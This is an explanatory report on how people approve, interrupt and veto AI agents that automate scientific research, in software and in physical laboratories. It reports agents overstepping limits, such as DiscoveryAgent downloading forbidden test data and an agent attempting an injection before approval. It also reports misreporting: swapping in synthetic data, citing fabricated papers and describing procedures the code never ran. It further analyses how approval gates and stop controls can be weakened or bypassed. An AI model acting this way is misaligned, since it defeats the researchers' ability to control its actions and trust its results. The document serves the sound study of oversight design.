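# Human Oversight and Veto in AI Systems That Automate Scientific Research

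## What are research agents, and what can a person control in them?

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a scientific study by itself, such as searching the literature, proposing a hypothesis, running the experiment, analysing the data and drafting the paper. Nearly all current research agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce prose and computer code, and they use tools such as literature databases and code interpreters. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a program as an agent if it chooses its own next action within a stage of research, rather than relying on a person to prompt it at every step.

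Attempts to automate research predate language models. In 2004, the Robot Scientist automated the full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics. Ding and colleagues point out that the Robot Scientist and its successors recorded their hypotheses and the origins of those hypotheses in machine-readable form, so anyone could audit a claim afterwards. Newer agents cover a much wider range of research, but most keep no such record.

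People who use these agents can keep control by stopping the work, checking an agent's claims against the evidence, and challenging a claim and getting a recorded answer. How each of these works in practice depends on what the agent does and where a person is already involved in the process.

### One study, from question to paper

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, covers every stage of a study in machine learning, a field where the experiments are computer programs. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes how it produced papers for a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's leading conferences. The workshop was about the limits of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked, and the team gave the agent that broad theme as its starting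 point.

The agent begins with the literature search and the hypothesis. It writes short proposals that, like a paper's abstract, each give a problem, a method and an expected outcome. As it writes, it queries academic databases and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.

The agent designs experiments as it runs them. For each one, it writes a plan and the code, runs the code, and marks the attempt as buggy if it crashes. Attempts branch into a tree of variants, which grows in four stages: building a rough prototype, tuning settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations (reruns that test how much each component contributes). The prototype stage ends when a version runs. Tuning ends when the training curves settle and the code works on at least two datasets. The other two stages end when the computing budget runs out. A language model then picks the most promising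 branch to continue from.

The agent plots its results, and a model that can read images checks the plots and returns unclear or misleading ones to be fixed. The agent also repeats experiments with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of a run, to get an average and a spread. Then it fills in a conference template, adds citations and revises the text. Finally, an automated reviewer writes five reviews and merges them into a verdict. The process takes from several hours to more than fifteen.

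This workflow has many gates, fixed points where the agent must stop until its work passes a check, but software does all the checking. One of these checks, the automated reviewer, leans towards letting papers through. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. But it would have accepted 52% of the papers that the real conference rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers differ.

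People acted at other points. The team selected the most promising outputs at each stage and chose three finished manuscripts based on whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. Nobody edited the manuscripts or the code. Lu and colleagues argue that this selection only saved money, because the system would have produced the same papers anyway, among others. That argument holds for the papers but less so for the submission, because a person had checked the code before any reviewer saw the result.

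One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew all three, as it had planned to do regardless of the scores, because the field had no settled standards for disclosing and evaluating such work. The success was also modest. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

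### Where people stood in Robin and Co-Scientist

In biology, someone has to do the lab work. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, combines agents that read literature with one that analyses data. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how FutureHouse used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin proposed increasing the ability of certain retinal cells to engulf debris and assessed molecules that might do this. People tested ten of them. Robin analysed the data, identified one that worked, and proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which people also ran. It also used the first round of data to propose a second set of drugs, the best of which was ripasudil, already used to treat glaucoma.

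FutureHouse credits Robin with every hypothesis, choice of experiment, data analysis and main figure, and its own staff with the physical work. The staff therefore had a kind of veto, since no experiment could happen unless they carried it out. Rodriques and colleagues mention no proposal that the bench scientists turned down, so it is unclear whether the staff ever used this veto.

Google's Co-Scientist stops earlier, at hypotheses and research plans. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and enter them in a tournament. Each hypothesis starts with a chess-style rating of 1,200, and a language model picks the winner of a simulated debate between two hypotheses. Scientists set the goal, can add their own ideas or reviews along the way, and choose from the top of the system's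 ranking at the end.

For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, the team showed oncologists the thirty highest-ranked drug candidates. The oncologists picked five for laboratory testing, favouring drugs that act on several disease pathways at once, and three of the five inhibited the cancer cells. In a separate run, the system worked without expert feedback and had to propose drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence. Experts again chose three from its list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked against several cell lines. The experts made real choices, but only among the candidates the tournament had ranked highest, so they could not pick a good one that it had ranked low.

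Both teams stress that a scientist would always be in the loop, according to Nature Asia. That can mean very different jobs, from carrying out an experiment chosen by a machine to rejecting twenty-five of its thirty suggestions. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) report that people chose the problems in all of the laboratory-validated discoveries they reviewed for *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As of July 2026, they knew of no agent that had made a new discovery and confirmed it by its own experiments from end to end.

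### How much people now delegate

The best current measure of delegation comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimates how often the company's own agents complete research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

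Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing the code that serves finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports rates from the same data of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure. People still did most of the planning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that when OpenAI sorted its agents' work by phase of research earlier in the year, high-level planning was rare.

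These are one company's estimates about its own staff and tools, and they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers handed over. Completing a task without help also doesn't mean that anyone has checked the result. TechRadar notes that assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial work to correct.

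### The faults that controls must catch

Some of those mistakes recur across systems. An agent may propose a design that no laboratory could carry out or that could not answer the research question. Co-Scientist has a reviewing agent that breaks down hypotheses, partly to find faulty protocols. Gottweis and colleagues found that this agent needed web search to screen out ideas that looked new but were implausible.

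An agent may also cite a paper that does not exist or report a number that no run produced. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report fabricated citations even in papers that leading venues accepted. An agent's paper may also describe a different procedure from the one its code ran. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among the AI Scientist's common failures, along with inaccurate citations and a lack of methodological rigour. A mismatch between paper and code is hard to spot because the text can be coherent, so a reader has to open the code to find it.

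The last kind is a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, which can happen even when the numbers are real and the code is correct. The agent may have beaten only a weak baseline, or reported the best of many attempts without mentioning the rest, and Ding and colleagues name both problems.

### Veto, traceable claim, rebuttal path

A veto is a person's decision to stop a step, a study or a publication, which the agent cannot override. Its purpose is to limit damage. Sakana vetoed publication when it withdrew its three papers, though this veto was unusual because it had nothing to do with their quality. A veto does not repair anything, and the person who uses it still needs a way to find out that something is wrong.

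A traceable claim is a statement in the agent's output with a recorded link to the data, code run or source that should support it. Such links are scarce. Ding and colleagues found that, of 24 working research systems, 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the seeds or execution logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. Co-Scientist cites literature for its proposals, but Gottweis and colleagues list tracing claims to particular figures or data within a source as future work.

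A rebuttal path is a defined procedure for challenging a claim, answering the challenge and recording the claim's new status, such as confirmed, narrowed or withdrawn. Objections can be challenged in the same way. Journals already do this slowly, through published corrections. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a correction to a well-known result in autonomous materials discovery. The experiments stayed the same, but the correction described the "novel" compounds as new only to the prediction platform, not to science, and dropped one compound that had leaked from the training data. A research agent with a rebuttal path could go through the same exchange before publication.

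Suppose an agent writes that it removed duplicate records before training a model. A reader follows a trace from that sentence to the script and finds no such step. The reader files an objection, and the agent must rerun the experiment or withdraw the claim. If it does neither, a person can veto the paper. The reader needs the trace to confirm the error, and the objection might go unanswered without the rebuttal path.

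### Approving and watching

A person can hold a veto over a research agent in two main ways. Under step-by-step approval, the agent waits for permission before each action, so work stalls if nobody responds. Under supervision with a right to interrupt, the agent continues unless someone stops it, which lets errors through when nobody is paying attention. Standing approval falls between these, with permission given once for a bounded set of later actions, such as up to fifty runs on a named dataset.

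Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, expect laboratories to move towards watching, with "human-on-the-loop" hubs that coordinate many agents. OpenAI's figures suggest that the pressure to do so is strong. Infobae reports that in October each of its researchers ran, on average, 5.7 working days' worth of agent labour per calendar day, and that two thirds of them had four or more agents running at once at peak times. Someone running four agents can hardly approve every step each one takes, and probably cannot watch all four closely either.

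Under either arrangement, a control works only if the person sees what matters, can judge it, acts in time, and is obeyed. A reviewer who has the manuscript but not the code will miss a mismatch between the two, however carefully they read. Judging takes expertise, hours of work, and a willingness to doubt. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens that willingness.

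A person has little time to intervene when an agent can go from idea to manuscript overnight. A late veto on a computer experiment wastes some computing budget, but with a physical experiment or a publication, the harm may already have happened. The software around the agent has to enforce a veto, because a language model may not follow a written instruction to wait for permission. A veto also requires a person with the authority to order it, which raises the question of who is responsible for the result.

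## How are stopping points built into research software?

Developers can build a stopping point into the program that runs an agent, so that the next step cannot start until a person responds. They can also write it into the agent's instructions, but the model may fail to stop and ask.

Six systems for research done entirely on computers cover the main designs for stopping points. They differ in what triggers a pause, what the person sees, which decisions the person can make, and what happens if nobody answers.

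### Nine fixed gates in NORA

NORA is a research agent for spatial data science, the analysis of data tied to places on a map. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists nine points where the agent stops for a person. The user answers an intake interview, selects an idea, authorises any download that is very large or needs a login or access key, and approves any use of synthetic data. During automated review, the user can guide each round of criticism and has to resolve any blocked state. The user then approves the report on the findings before NORA turns it into a paper, and also approves the rendering of certain diagrams and the final submission.

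Synthetic data are numbers that a program generates to stand in for real measurements. They are useful for testing code, but an agent that cannot get the real data can also run its whole analysis on them and report the result as a finding. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) saw something close to this when they tested an adapted version of the AI Scientist alongside their own system. The adapted AI Scientist often built its methods on synthetic data, although they had given it real datasets. A check for crashes would not catch the substitution, because code runs just as well on invented numbers.

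In a NORA test study of crime in Atlanta, the agent could not access the police data online. It reported the gap, and the researcher supplied an official file. When a software library failed in the same study, NORA replaced a planned neural network with a tree-based model. NORA needs approval to substitute data but not to change the method, and none of the researcher's seven recorded interventions was a decision about the new model.

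Another study used old street-view images to measure the height of houses' ground floors in a flood-prone New Jersey town. NORA prompted the researcher for a key to an outside elevation service. The researcher refused and told it to use the elevation stored with each image, so the veto worked as intended. NORA also relied on an incomplete map of the town's buildings and missed about 80 images it could have retrieved. It has no gate for checking whether a dataset is complete. The researcher intervened about a dozen times, mostly by giving unprompted instructions rather than by responding at a gate.

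Zhou and colleagues count the human checkpoints as part of NORA's harness, the software around the model, and write that "skills encode intent and the harness encodes guarantees". Skills are the text files that hold the workflow. The checkpoints they describe are not guaranteed, however, because the model reads a skill file and then decides which actions to take. A script inspects every command before it runs, but it looks for destructive operations, such as deleting whole folders or writing to system directories. Zhou and colleagues mention no check for a missing approval. As described, the software would stop NORA from deleting a folder, but whether NORA waits for approval before using synthetic data depends on the model following its instructions.

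They also don't specify what happens if nobody responds. NORA saves its position when a session ends, so a run can at least resume from there.

### Deciding before the results in HLER

HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research) controls what the researcher knows at each gate. The version described in *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) had two gates, one for choosing the research question and one for approving publication. Three months later, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) added a third between them for the identification strategy, the argument for why a comparison in the data reveals a cause and not just a correlation.

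At the question gate, before any estimates exist, the lead researcher picks from candidate questions that have passed a feasibility check or asks for a new batch. At the identification gate, the researcher approves or rejects the identification strategy before the final estimates are visible. At the publication gate, the researcher sees the finished paper and decides whether to publish it.

The order matters because an economist can usually analyse the same data in many defensible ways, with different years, comparison groups or control variables. If there is no real effect and the economist tries twenty independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An economist who chooses the analysis after seeing the results can therefore report a false positive more often than not. If they commit to one analysis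 in advance, the chance stays at 5%.

In ordinary research, scientists can pre-register a study by filing their question and analysis plan before they see the results. Sticking to the plan usually depends on their own discipline. HLER builds the same commitment into the software, and Zhu and colleagues argue that bypassing it therefore takes deliberate effort. They also think the commitment is more necessary with agents, since an agent can try thousands of analyses while a person can try only a handful.

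The resemblance has limits. In the March version, a profiling agent calculates correlations between variables before HLER proposes any questions, so the proposed questions may already favour correlated variables. A researcher who dislikes an answer can also start again with another strategy, because a run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs roughly a dollar in model fees. A public, dated registration would make such restarts easier to spot. HLER logs its runs, but the logs help outsiders only if the researcher releases all of them.

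The publication gate offers no such protection, because by then the researcher knows the result. According to Zhu and Wang, the researcher decides at this gate whether the paper is credible and interesting enough. Dropping studies because they are uninteresting creates publication bias, in which null results tend to go unpublished. HLER partly guards against this by recording each refusal.

In one run, HLER proposed to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme was introduced. The comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme. At the identification stage, a diagnostic script found that they had already diverged before it began. The study still went through several drafts, and the early ones understated the problem. The lead researcher rejected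 it only at the publication gate, so the system stopped the error before publication but not at the gate meant to catch it. The case also shows that the researcher can see some outcome data before approving a strategy, which is hard to avoid because the diagnostic needs those data.

Zhu and colleagues report far fewer faulty outputs with HLER's full design than without it, though that design also replaces model-written analysis code with fixed scripts. They do not say what happens if the lead researcher never responds at a gate.

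### Pauses that the system chooses

Fixed gates interrupt the researcher even when there is nothing to decide. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive alternative called SmartPause, which stops the run and gives the researcher the decision when the system's estimated uncertainty at a stage exceeds a threshold. The system divides a machine-learning study into 23 stages, and its user picks one of seven modes, from no pauses to approval of every stage.

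SmartPause adjusts its threshold to the researcher's past choices, so it stops more often at stages where the researcher frequently overrides the system and lets consistently approved stages continue without pausing. Liu and colleagues give no formula for the uncertainty or the threshold. The release notes for aiming-lab's *AutoResearchClaw v0.4.0* also mention a feature that learns from the user's review patterns, but do not explain it.

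At each pause, the user gets an interactive prompt listing the available actions, according to the project's *HITL Guide* (HITL stands for "human in the loop"). Whoever starts a run can remove every pause with one option, called auto-approve. This suggests that the pauses are part of the program and not of the model's instructions.

A warning does not stop a run unless the program is set to pause when the warning appears. In one fully automatic run, AutoResearchClaw compared eight methods for testing a model, and all eight gave exactly the same result. A checker flagged this as suspicious, but the run continued and produced a paper that could not answer its research question.

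Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, leave the timing to another agent. Their system, Deep Research, works mainly on biology, in cycles of planning, searching or analysing, and reflection. After each cycle, a "continue research" agent decides whether to go on or consult the user. It should pause if:

- findings contradict each other in a way that affects the main hypothesis
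- the user's intention is ambiguous
- the possible next steps lead in incompatible directions
- the same evidence supports competing conclusions
- the next step is a complex analysis that the user did not request
- the hypothesis is well supported and has stopped changing
- further work would add little.

The user sees the current hypothesis and a list of proposed tasks. They can approve the plan, remove or change tasks, supply more data, or set a new objective. By default, this mode allows at most five cycles. A fully autonomous mode allows twenty cycles, with no human checkpoints between them.

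The conditions are sensible, but a model has to recognise when they are met. Suppose an analysis drops half the patients by mistake and the result happens to agree with the literature. The next step looks clear, so nothing prompts the agent to pause. SmartPause can also miss errors when the system is confident and wrong. Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only their data analysis agent, so nobody knows how often the "continue research" agent pauses when it should. They also do not say what the system does if a request for feedback goes unanswered.

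### How careless approval removes a gate

Another weakness of SmartPause comes from how it learns. A researcher can approve work without reading it, so a stage can build up a perfect approval record because the work is good or because the reviewer is careless. As described, SmartPause would pause less in both cases.

In an example with invented numbers, the threshold for experiment designs starts at 0.50, rises by 0.05 after each approval and falls by 0.10 after each rejection. The system receives four designs, each with an estimated uncertainty of 0.62. Designs 2 and 4 both mistakenly tune the model on data reserved for the final test.

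| Design | Careless reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | Threshold 0.50: pause, approves | Threshold 0.50: pause, approves |
| 2 (flawed) | Threshold 0.55: pause, approves | Threshold 0.55: pause, rejects |
| 3 (sound) | Threshold 0.60: pause, approves | Threshold 0.45: pause, approves |
| 4 (flawed) | Threshold 0.65: no pause | Threshold 0.50: pause, can reject |

The careless reviewer's threshold now stays at 0.65, because only a decision can lower it and the reviewer makes decisions only when the system pauses. Later designs with an uncertainty of 0.62 all go through without being seen, even if the reviewer has since become more careful. This works like a standing approval that nobody decided to grant or set limits on.

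Liu and colleagues do not give enough detail to show how many pauses this loop could remove in AutoResearchClaw. In co-pilot mode, the run stops at six fixed stages, including experiment design, and SmartPause adds pauses elsewhere. If past approvals cannot affect those six stops, the loop can remove only the extra pauses. The failure is inferred from the design and has not been observed, because the experiments used scripted interventions instead of live researchers. They therefore could not show whether SmartPause learns from good judgement or from hasty approvals.

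One remedy is to pause at random on a small share of the work that would otherwise go through. If the program paused on one design in ten, the reviewer would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the next twenty. The program could also occasionally insert a design with a known flaw and stop counting approvals from anyone who approves it. A third option is to give approvals less weight as they age. AutoResearchClaw already does this with the lessons it stores from earlier runs, halving their weight every 30 days by default, but Liu and colleagues do not say that it does the same with approvals.

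### Interrupting at any moment in ResearStudio

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) lets the user pause the agent at any moment, edit the plan or the code, disable a script, run their own commands, return to an earlier version, and then resume. Its web page shows the agent's plan, its files and a live log of its actions, and displays every script before it runs.

When someone requests a pause, the code suspends all calls to the language models, so the agent cannot choose another action, regardless of its instructions. Yang and Weng do not specify whether this also stops a command that has already started, which matters if the command is deleting files or running an expensive experiment.

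Editing the plan gives the user less power than pausing, because an edit is a strong suggestion rather than a veto. Yang and Weng deliberately give people and the agent equal authority to change anything in the workspace, and the planning agent revises the to-do list after each task. If a user deletes a step, nothing in the published design prevents the planner from putting it back.

The agent continues unless someone intervenes. A typical task has about 25 steps and takes about 20 minutes, or an average of 48 seconds per step, so a user who hopes to catch a bad script before it runs has to watch almost continuously. The agent scored 74% on the test set of GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, but Yang and Weng ran all their tests without human intervention. The score is therefore evidence that the agent can perform well with the controls added, but it doesn't measure whether the controls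 help users.

### Steering between hypotheses in DiscoveryAgent

DiscoveryAgent gives the scientist fewer, larger decisions. It investigates one hypothesis per round. A director agent sends tasks to other agents that write code, analyse data or search the web. The limit is usually 10 or 25 tasks per round. When the round ends, control returns to the scientist.

The scientist sees a report on the latest round, a summary of everything found so far, and several candidate hypotheses, each with a justification and an analysis plan. They can accept or edit a hypothesis, ask for new ones, or write their own. They can also add general guidance, such as a rule against causal language. To help them decide, an audit agent answers questions about the code and records. It has no tools for editing files, so that it doesn't change the work while answering.

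In one study, an astronomer supplied hypotheses over fifteen rounds while the system trained 190 versions of a model that estimates the distances to galaxies. The astronomer said that working this way reduced approval fatigue, the habit of clicking through requests because there are too many. Queen and colleagues did not measure this effect, so the claim rests on one person's impression.

On a task about predicting the effects of protein mutations, the median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.551 for a run steered by a scientist and 0.531 for an autonomous run. The steered run did better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements. But it also used a stronger model to write code for much of the run, so the gain may not come from the scientist's steering.

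When a person reviews the work only at the end of a round, a mistake made during the round can affect everything that follows. In a genetics study, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, genes that descend from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, which put every gene starting with "CD" into one family. The error undermined the round's conclusion and was found only in a later audit. Requiring the biologist to approve every script would have given them an earlier chance to catch it, but would also have interrupted them far more often.

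In steering mode, the program pauses between rounds, saves the scientist's choice to a file, and loads that file when the run resumes. Queen and colleagues describe no time limit on the pause, and the saved records let a scientist leave and return later. In automatic mode, the system passes its own hypothesis straight to the director, and no step requires a human decision.

Within a round, much of the control comes from prompts. For example, the director has instructions to stay on the chosen hypothesis. In an early version of the autonomous protein run, DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it. The team identified the round in which the download occurred and restarted from an earlier saved state, with code that blocked known sources of the data and restricted file access. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

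### The six designs compared

In the table, "not stated" marks a point that the published description leaves open.

| System | What triggers a pause | What the person sees | Open decisions | If nobody answers | Code or prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORA | Nine fixed points | Varies: ideas, a data request, a report | Choose, approve, refuse, redirect | Not stated; the run can resume later | Workflow in text instructions; code check for approval not stated |
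| HLER | Three fixed points | Candidate questions; the strategy; the finished paper | Choose or ask for more questions; approve or refuse | Not stated | Code |
| AutoResearchClaw with SmartPause | Uncertainty above a learned threshold | The decision and available actions | Approve or override; full list not stated | Not stated | Apparently code; threshold formula not stated |
| Deep Research, semi-autonomous mode | An agent's judgement after each cycle | Current hypothesis and proposed tasks | Approve, change tasks, add data, change the objective | Not stated | An agent's judgement, with a limit on cycles; enforcement of the pause not stated |
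| ResearStudio | The user, at any moment | Live plan, files, scripts and log | Pause, edit, disable, roll back, resume | The agent continues | Code for the pause; effect on running commands not stated |
| DiscoveryAgent, steering mode | The end of each round | Reports, candidate hypotheses, answers from an audit agent | Accept, edit, regenerate, replace | Time limit not stated; the run can resume later | Code between rounds; largely prompts within them |

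## How is a veto built when the agent runs real instruments?

DiscoveryAgent's developers could undo a mistake by going back to an earlier saved state, which a physical laboratory doesn't have. Reactions use up their ingredients, some measurements destroy the sample, and a wrong voltage can damage the instrument.

Experiments also run for hours or days, so decisions come up when nobody is there. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories (where software chooses experiments and automated equipment runs them), notes that traditional laboratory safety assumes a person is present and able to intervene. Waiting for that person slows the work. In *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent ran a chemistry campaign over 128 hours, and the equipment stood idle for 94 of them, mainly at night and during a long stop to prepare hardware.

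Designers therefore have a person make much of the decision before the run starts. The person approves a set of limits, and software enforces them during the run.

### Checkpoints on a destructive instrument

Secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS) fires ions at a surface and weighs the charged fragments that come off to determine the material's composition at each depth. This destroys the spot, so nobody can repeat a bad measurement in the same place. *PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a SIMS instrument at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to study four thin films of tungsten oxide.

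In the published design, the researcher first describes the question, the samples, the required data quality and what to do when a measurement falls short. The agent drafts a plan, and the researcher decides whether the planned measurements are the right ones. The agent turns the plan into a program that contains the safety limits. The researcher reviews the program for safety and launches it by hand. From then on, the program enforces the limits, including those the agent wrote.

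The actual run seems to have followed a different order. According to the supplement, the first review checked the available measurement positions and the second covered the plan. The agent wrote the program only after the second approval, and the supplement mentions no separate review of the finished program.

Over twelve exchanges, the plan review corrected a height limit that would have kept the instrument from reaching any registered position. It also reordered the repeat measurements so that settings could not change between repeats on the same film. The researcher and the agent confirmed which film was in which position, because the data would not have revealed a mix-up.

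During the run, the program pauses at checkpoints set in the plan, in this case after every measurement. It continues only when the agent records one of four decisions:

- accept the measurement and move on
- correct a setting using a formula from the plan, discard the measurement and repeat it at a spare location
- retry once at a spare location with the same settings, if the problem looks temporary
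- escalate to the researcher and hold the run.

The plan called for 50 to 60 data points across the oxide layer, so the correction multiplies the current sputtering time by the number of points measured and divides by 55. The second film gave 48 points at a setting of 11, so its new setting was 11 × 48/55 = 9.6, rounded to 10. The third and fourth films gave 66 and 45 points, so their new settings were 13 and 9.

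If the agent escalates and nobody answers, the run stays paused. Most of the software systems in the previous section don't specify what happens in this case. But a pause would spoil the series of measurements in an experiment that tracks diffusion as a sample heats up, so Ievlev and colleagues would place a single checkpoint after the whole sequence.

The agent writes each decision to a shared record, and the program reads the record, applies the limits and chooses a safe moment to act. The researcher's instructions take the same route, so one log covers both. But the researcher gives those instructions in ordinary language, and the agent translates them into commands. Ievlev and colleagues do not say whether an order to stop can bypass the agent. If it cannot, the researcher's veto depends partly on the agent translating it correctly.

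The program can stop gracefully, after completing the current step, or immediately, losing at most the measurement in progress. The agent can stop a run on its own only if the operator has allowed it to for that run.

Ievlev and colleagues report one run of 35 measurements over 8.1 hours. The agent accepted 30 and discarded five. Three of the five led to the corrections above, and the other two came from a fault in the ion gun. After the first faulty measurement, the agent retried. The repeat was about 30% too weak, so the agent paused the run and an operator realigned the gun. Work resumed 13 minutes after the escalated measurement ended. The final results agreed with reference data the team had hidden from the agent, including how the films ranked by their content of a rare oxygen isotope.

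An operator attended for 40 minutes in total. According to the main text, the last 6.7 hours were free of operator intervention "at the instrument", but the supplement lists five human messages during the run, two of them in that stretch. One pointed out that the quality checks did not cover the alignment of the craters. The other told the agent to run to completion by itself. According to the supplement, a person also decided to reverse the order of the films in the second half, while the main text attributes that decision to the agent. People therefore contributed more than one escalation suggests, including by identifying a problem that the agent had not raised.

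The run shows that escalation worked on one real fault, but not how often the agent would miss a fault. It is also unclear how much of the work needed an agent, since the team later wrote a fixed program that reproduced the run's decisions from the logged data. Ievlev and colleagues reply that such a program is easy to write once the faults are known, and that the agent had to diagnose the gun problem without a rule for it.

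### One approval for a whole campaign

The system in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026, a different team from AutoResearchClaw's) relies on a standing approval. Its agent chose which samples to measure on an instrument that separates a mixture and weighs its components. People had prepared a plate of 28 wells, 24 with reactions and four with controls, to find which oxidant produced the most of an organic dye.

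Before the campaign, the researcher sees a card listing the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells the agent may use. The researcher approves all of it with one click, and the agent then picks each well without asking again. Software checks every request against the approved limits, and a second program on the instrument's computer checks that the method is on an approved list and the instrument is free.

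The researcher also has three controls for taking permission away:

| Control | What it blocks | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Execution toggle, switched off | The agent's next action that would change the laboratory's state | Analysis and drafting of requests; apparently anything already submitted |
| Stop | The agent's current turn | An injection under way, which finishes and enters the record; the campaign, until someone abandons it |
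| Emergency stop | New submissions, and the messages that wake the agent when results arrive, until a person releases it | An injection under way |

None of the three is described as interrupting an injection that has started. Letting the run finish is reasonable when it lasts seven minutes and uses a fraction of a microlitre, but it would be dangerous with an overheating reactor, where a separate safety mechanism would have to cut the heat.

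Liu and colleagues also do not say whether the emergency stop cancels runs still waiting in the instrument's queue, which holds up to 20. At the 15 minutes per injection they assumed in simulations, a full queue would take five hours. The Stop button may have only a brief effect, because each new result wakes the agent and it could start working again unless someone abandons the campaign or uses the emergency stop.

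The toggle's scope is unclear too. According to the main text, a campaign cannot begin unless the toggle is on, but the only permissions an appendix lists for it are registering plates and submitting single injections outside a campaign. A researcher would need to know whether switching it off halts an approved campaign.

In the physical campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, or requests to other software. The checks refused or deferred 12, all in the first 52 minutes. Only one of the 12 enforced a person's decision not to let the agent act yet. The agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on the toggle, and then posted the request for review. The other 11 prevented duplicate requests, clashes over the instrument and an overfull queue.

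The agent later worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. It flagged possible failed sample transfers in two wells, and chemists confirmed its judgement.

A standing approval is only as secure as the record that stores it, and the limits in this one were easy to change. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the new number went straight into the campaign record without a fresh approval. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, and the agent never exceeded its budget.

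Nobody used Stop or the emergency stop during the campaign. For those two, the paper shows only that the controls exist.

### A safety agent in a quantum laboratory

Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, go further and require approval from an AI safety agent, rather than a person, before each experiment begins. Their laboratory in Japan studies defects in diamond whose quantum spins respond to microwave pulses. People assembled the apparatus and configured the safety agent with fixed operating limits, including maximum voltage and power.

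On safety, Mansouri and colleagues show only that the safety agent exists. They report no refusals by the agent and no test in which it faced a deliberately unsafe design. They also do not say whether the equipment would reject an excessive voltage if the agent approved it by mistake.

The errors it does report were scientific, and other agents caught them. An agent acting as principal investigator rejected 75 research proposals, along with an experimental design that could not distinguish the new theory from ordinary interpolation. It also ruled the first main experiment inconclusive because the control measurements had failed, even though the results had met all ten accuracy criteria. The signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning, then by another 2.9% when someone switched on the room lights. The agents changed the procedure but kept the criteria, and a six-hour repeat passed every check.

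These rejections are a good sign for the quality of the research. They are not vetoes, though, because no person made them.

### Preset limits or live approval?

None of these teams ran the same experiment under both arrangements, so the choice between them rests mostly on argument. Preset limits suit quantities that a program can compare with a number, such as voltage, temperature or distance. They work at any hour and don't depend on a person who may tire of approving each step. People can also set them carefully. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes a toolkit called PhysKit, whose users base hardware limits on levels the equipment can sustain, below its absolute maximum. A fixed check rejects any experiment with a setting out of range. It also rejects any with a setting missing, so the program never fills in a default that nobody chose.

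A check like this does not need a language model. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago. They advise treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller" and putting limits in the instrument's firmware or control software wherever possible. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) describes a set-up similar to Mansouri and colleagues', in which a fixed program checks every hardware request, a person must approve changes to the instrument drivers, and the agent can record that it needs human help. For voltage and power limits, this seems the better design, because comparing a requested value with a limit does not require a safety agent, and including one adds a way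 to fail.

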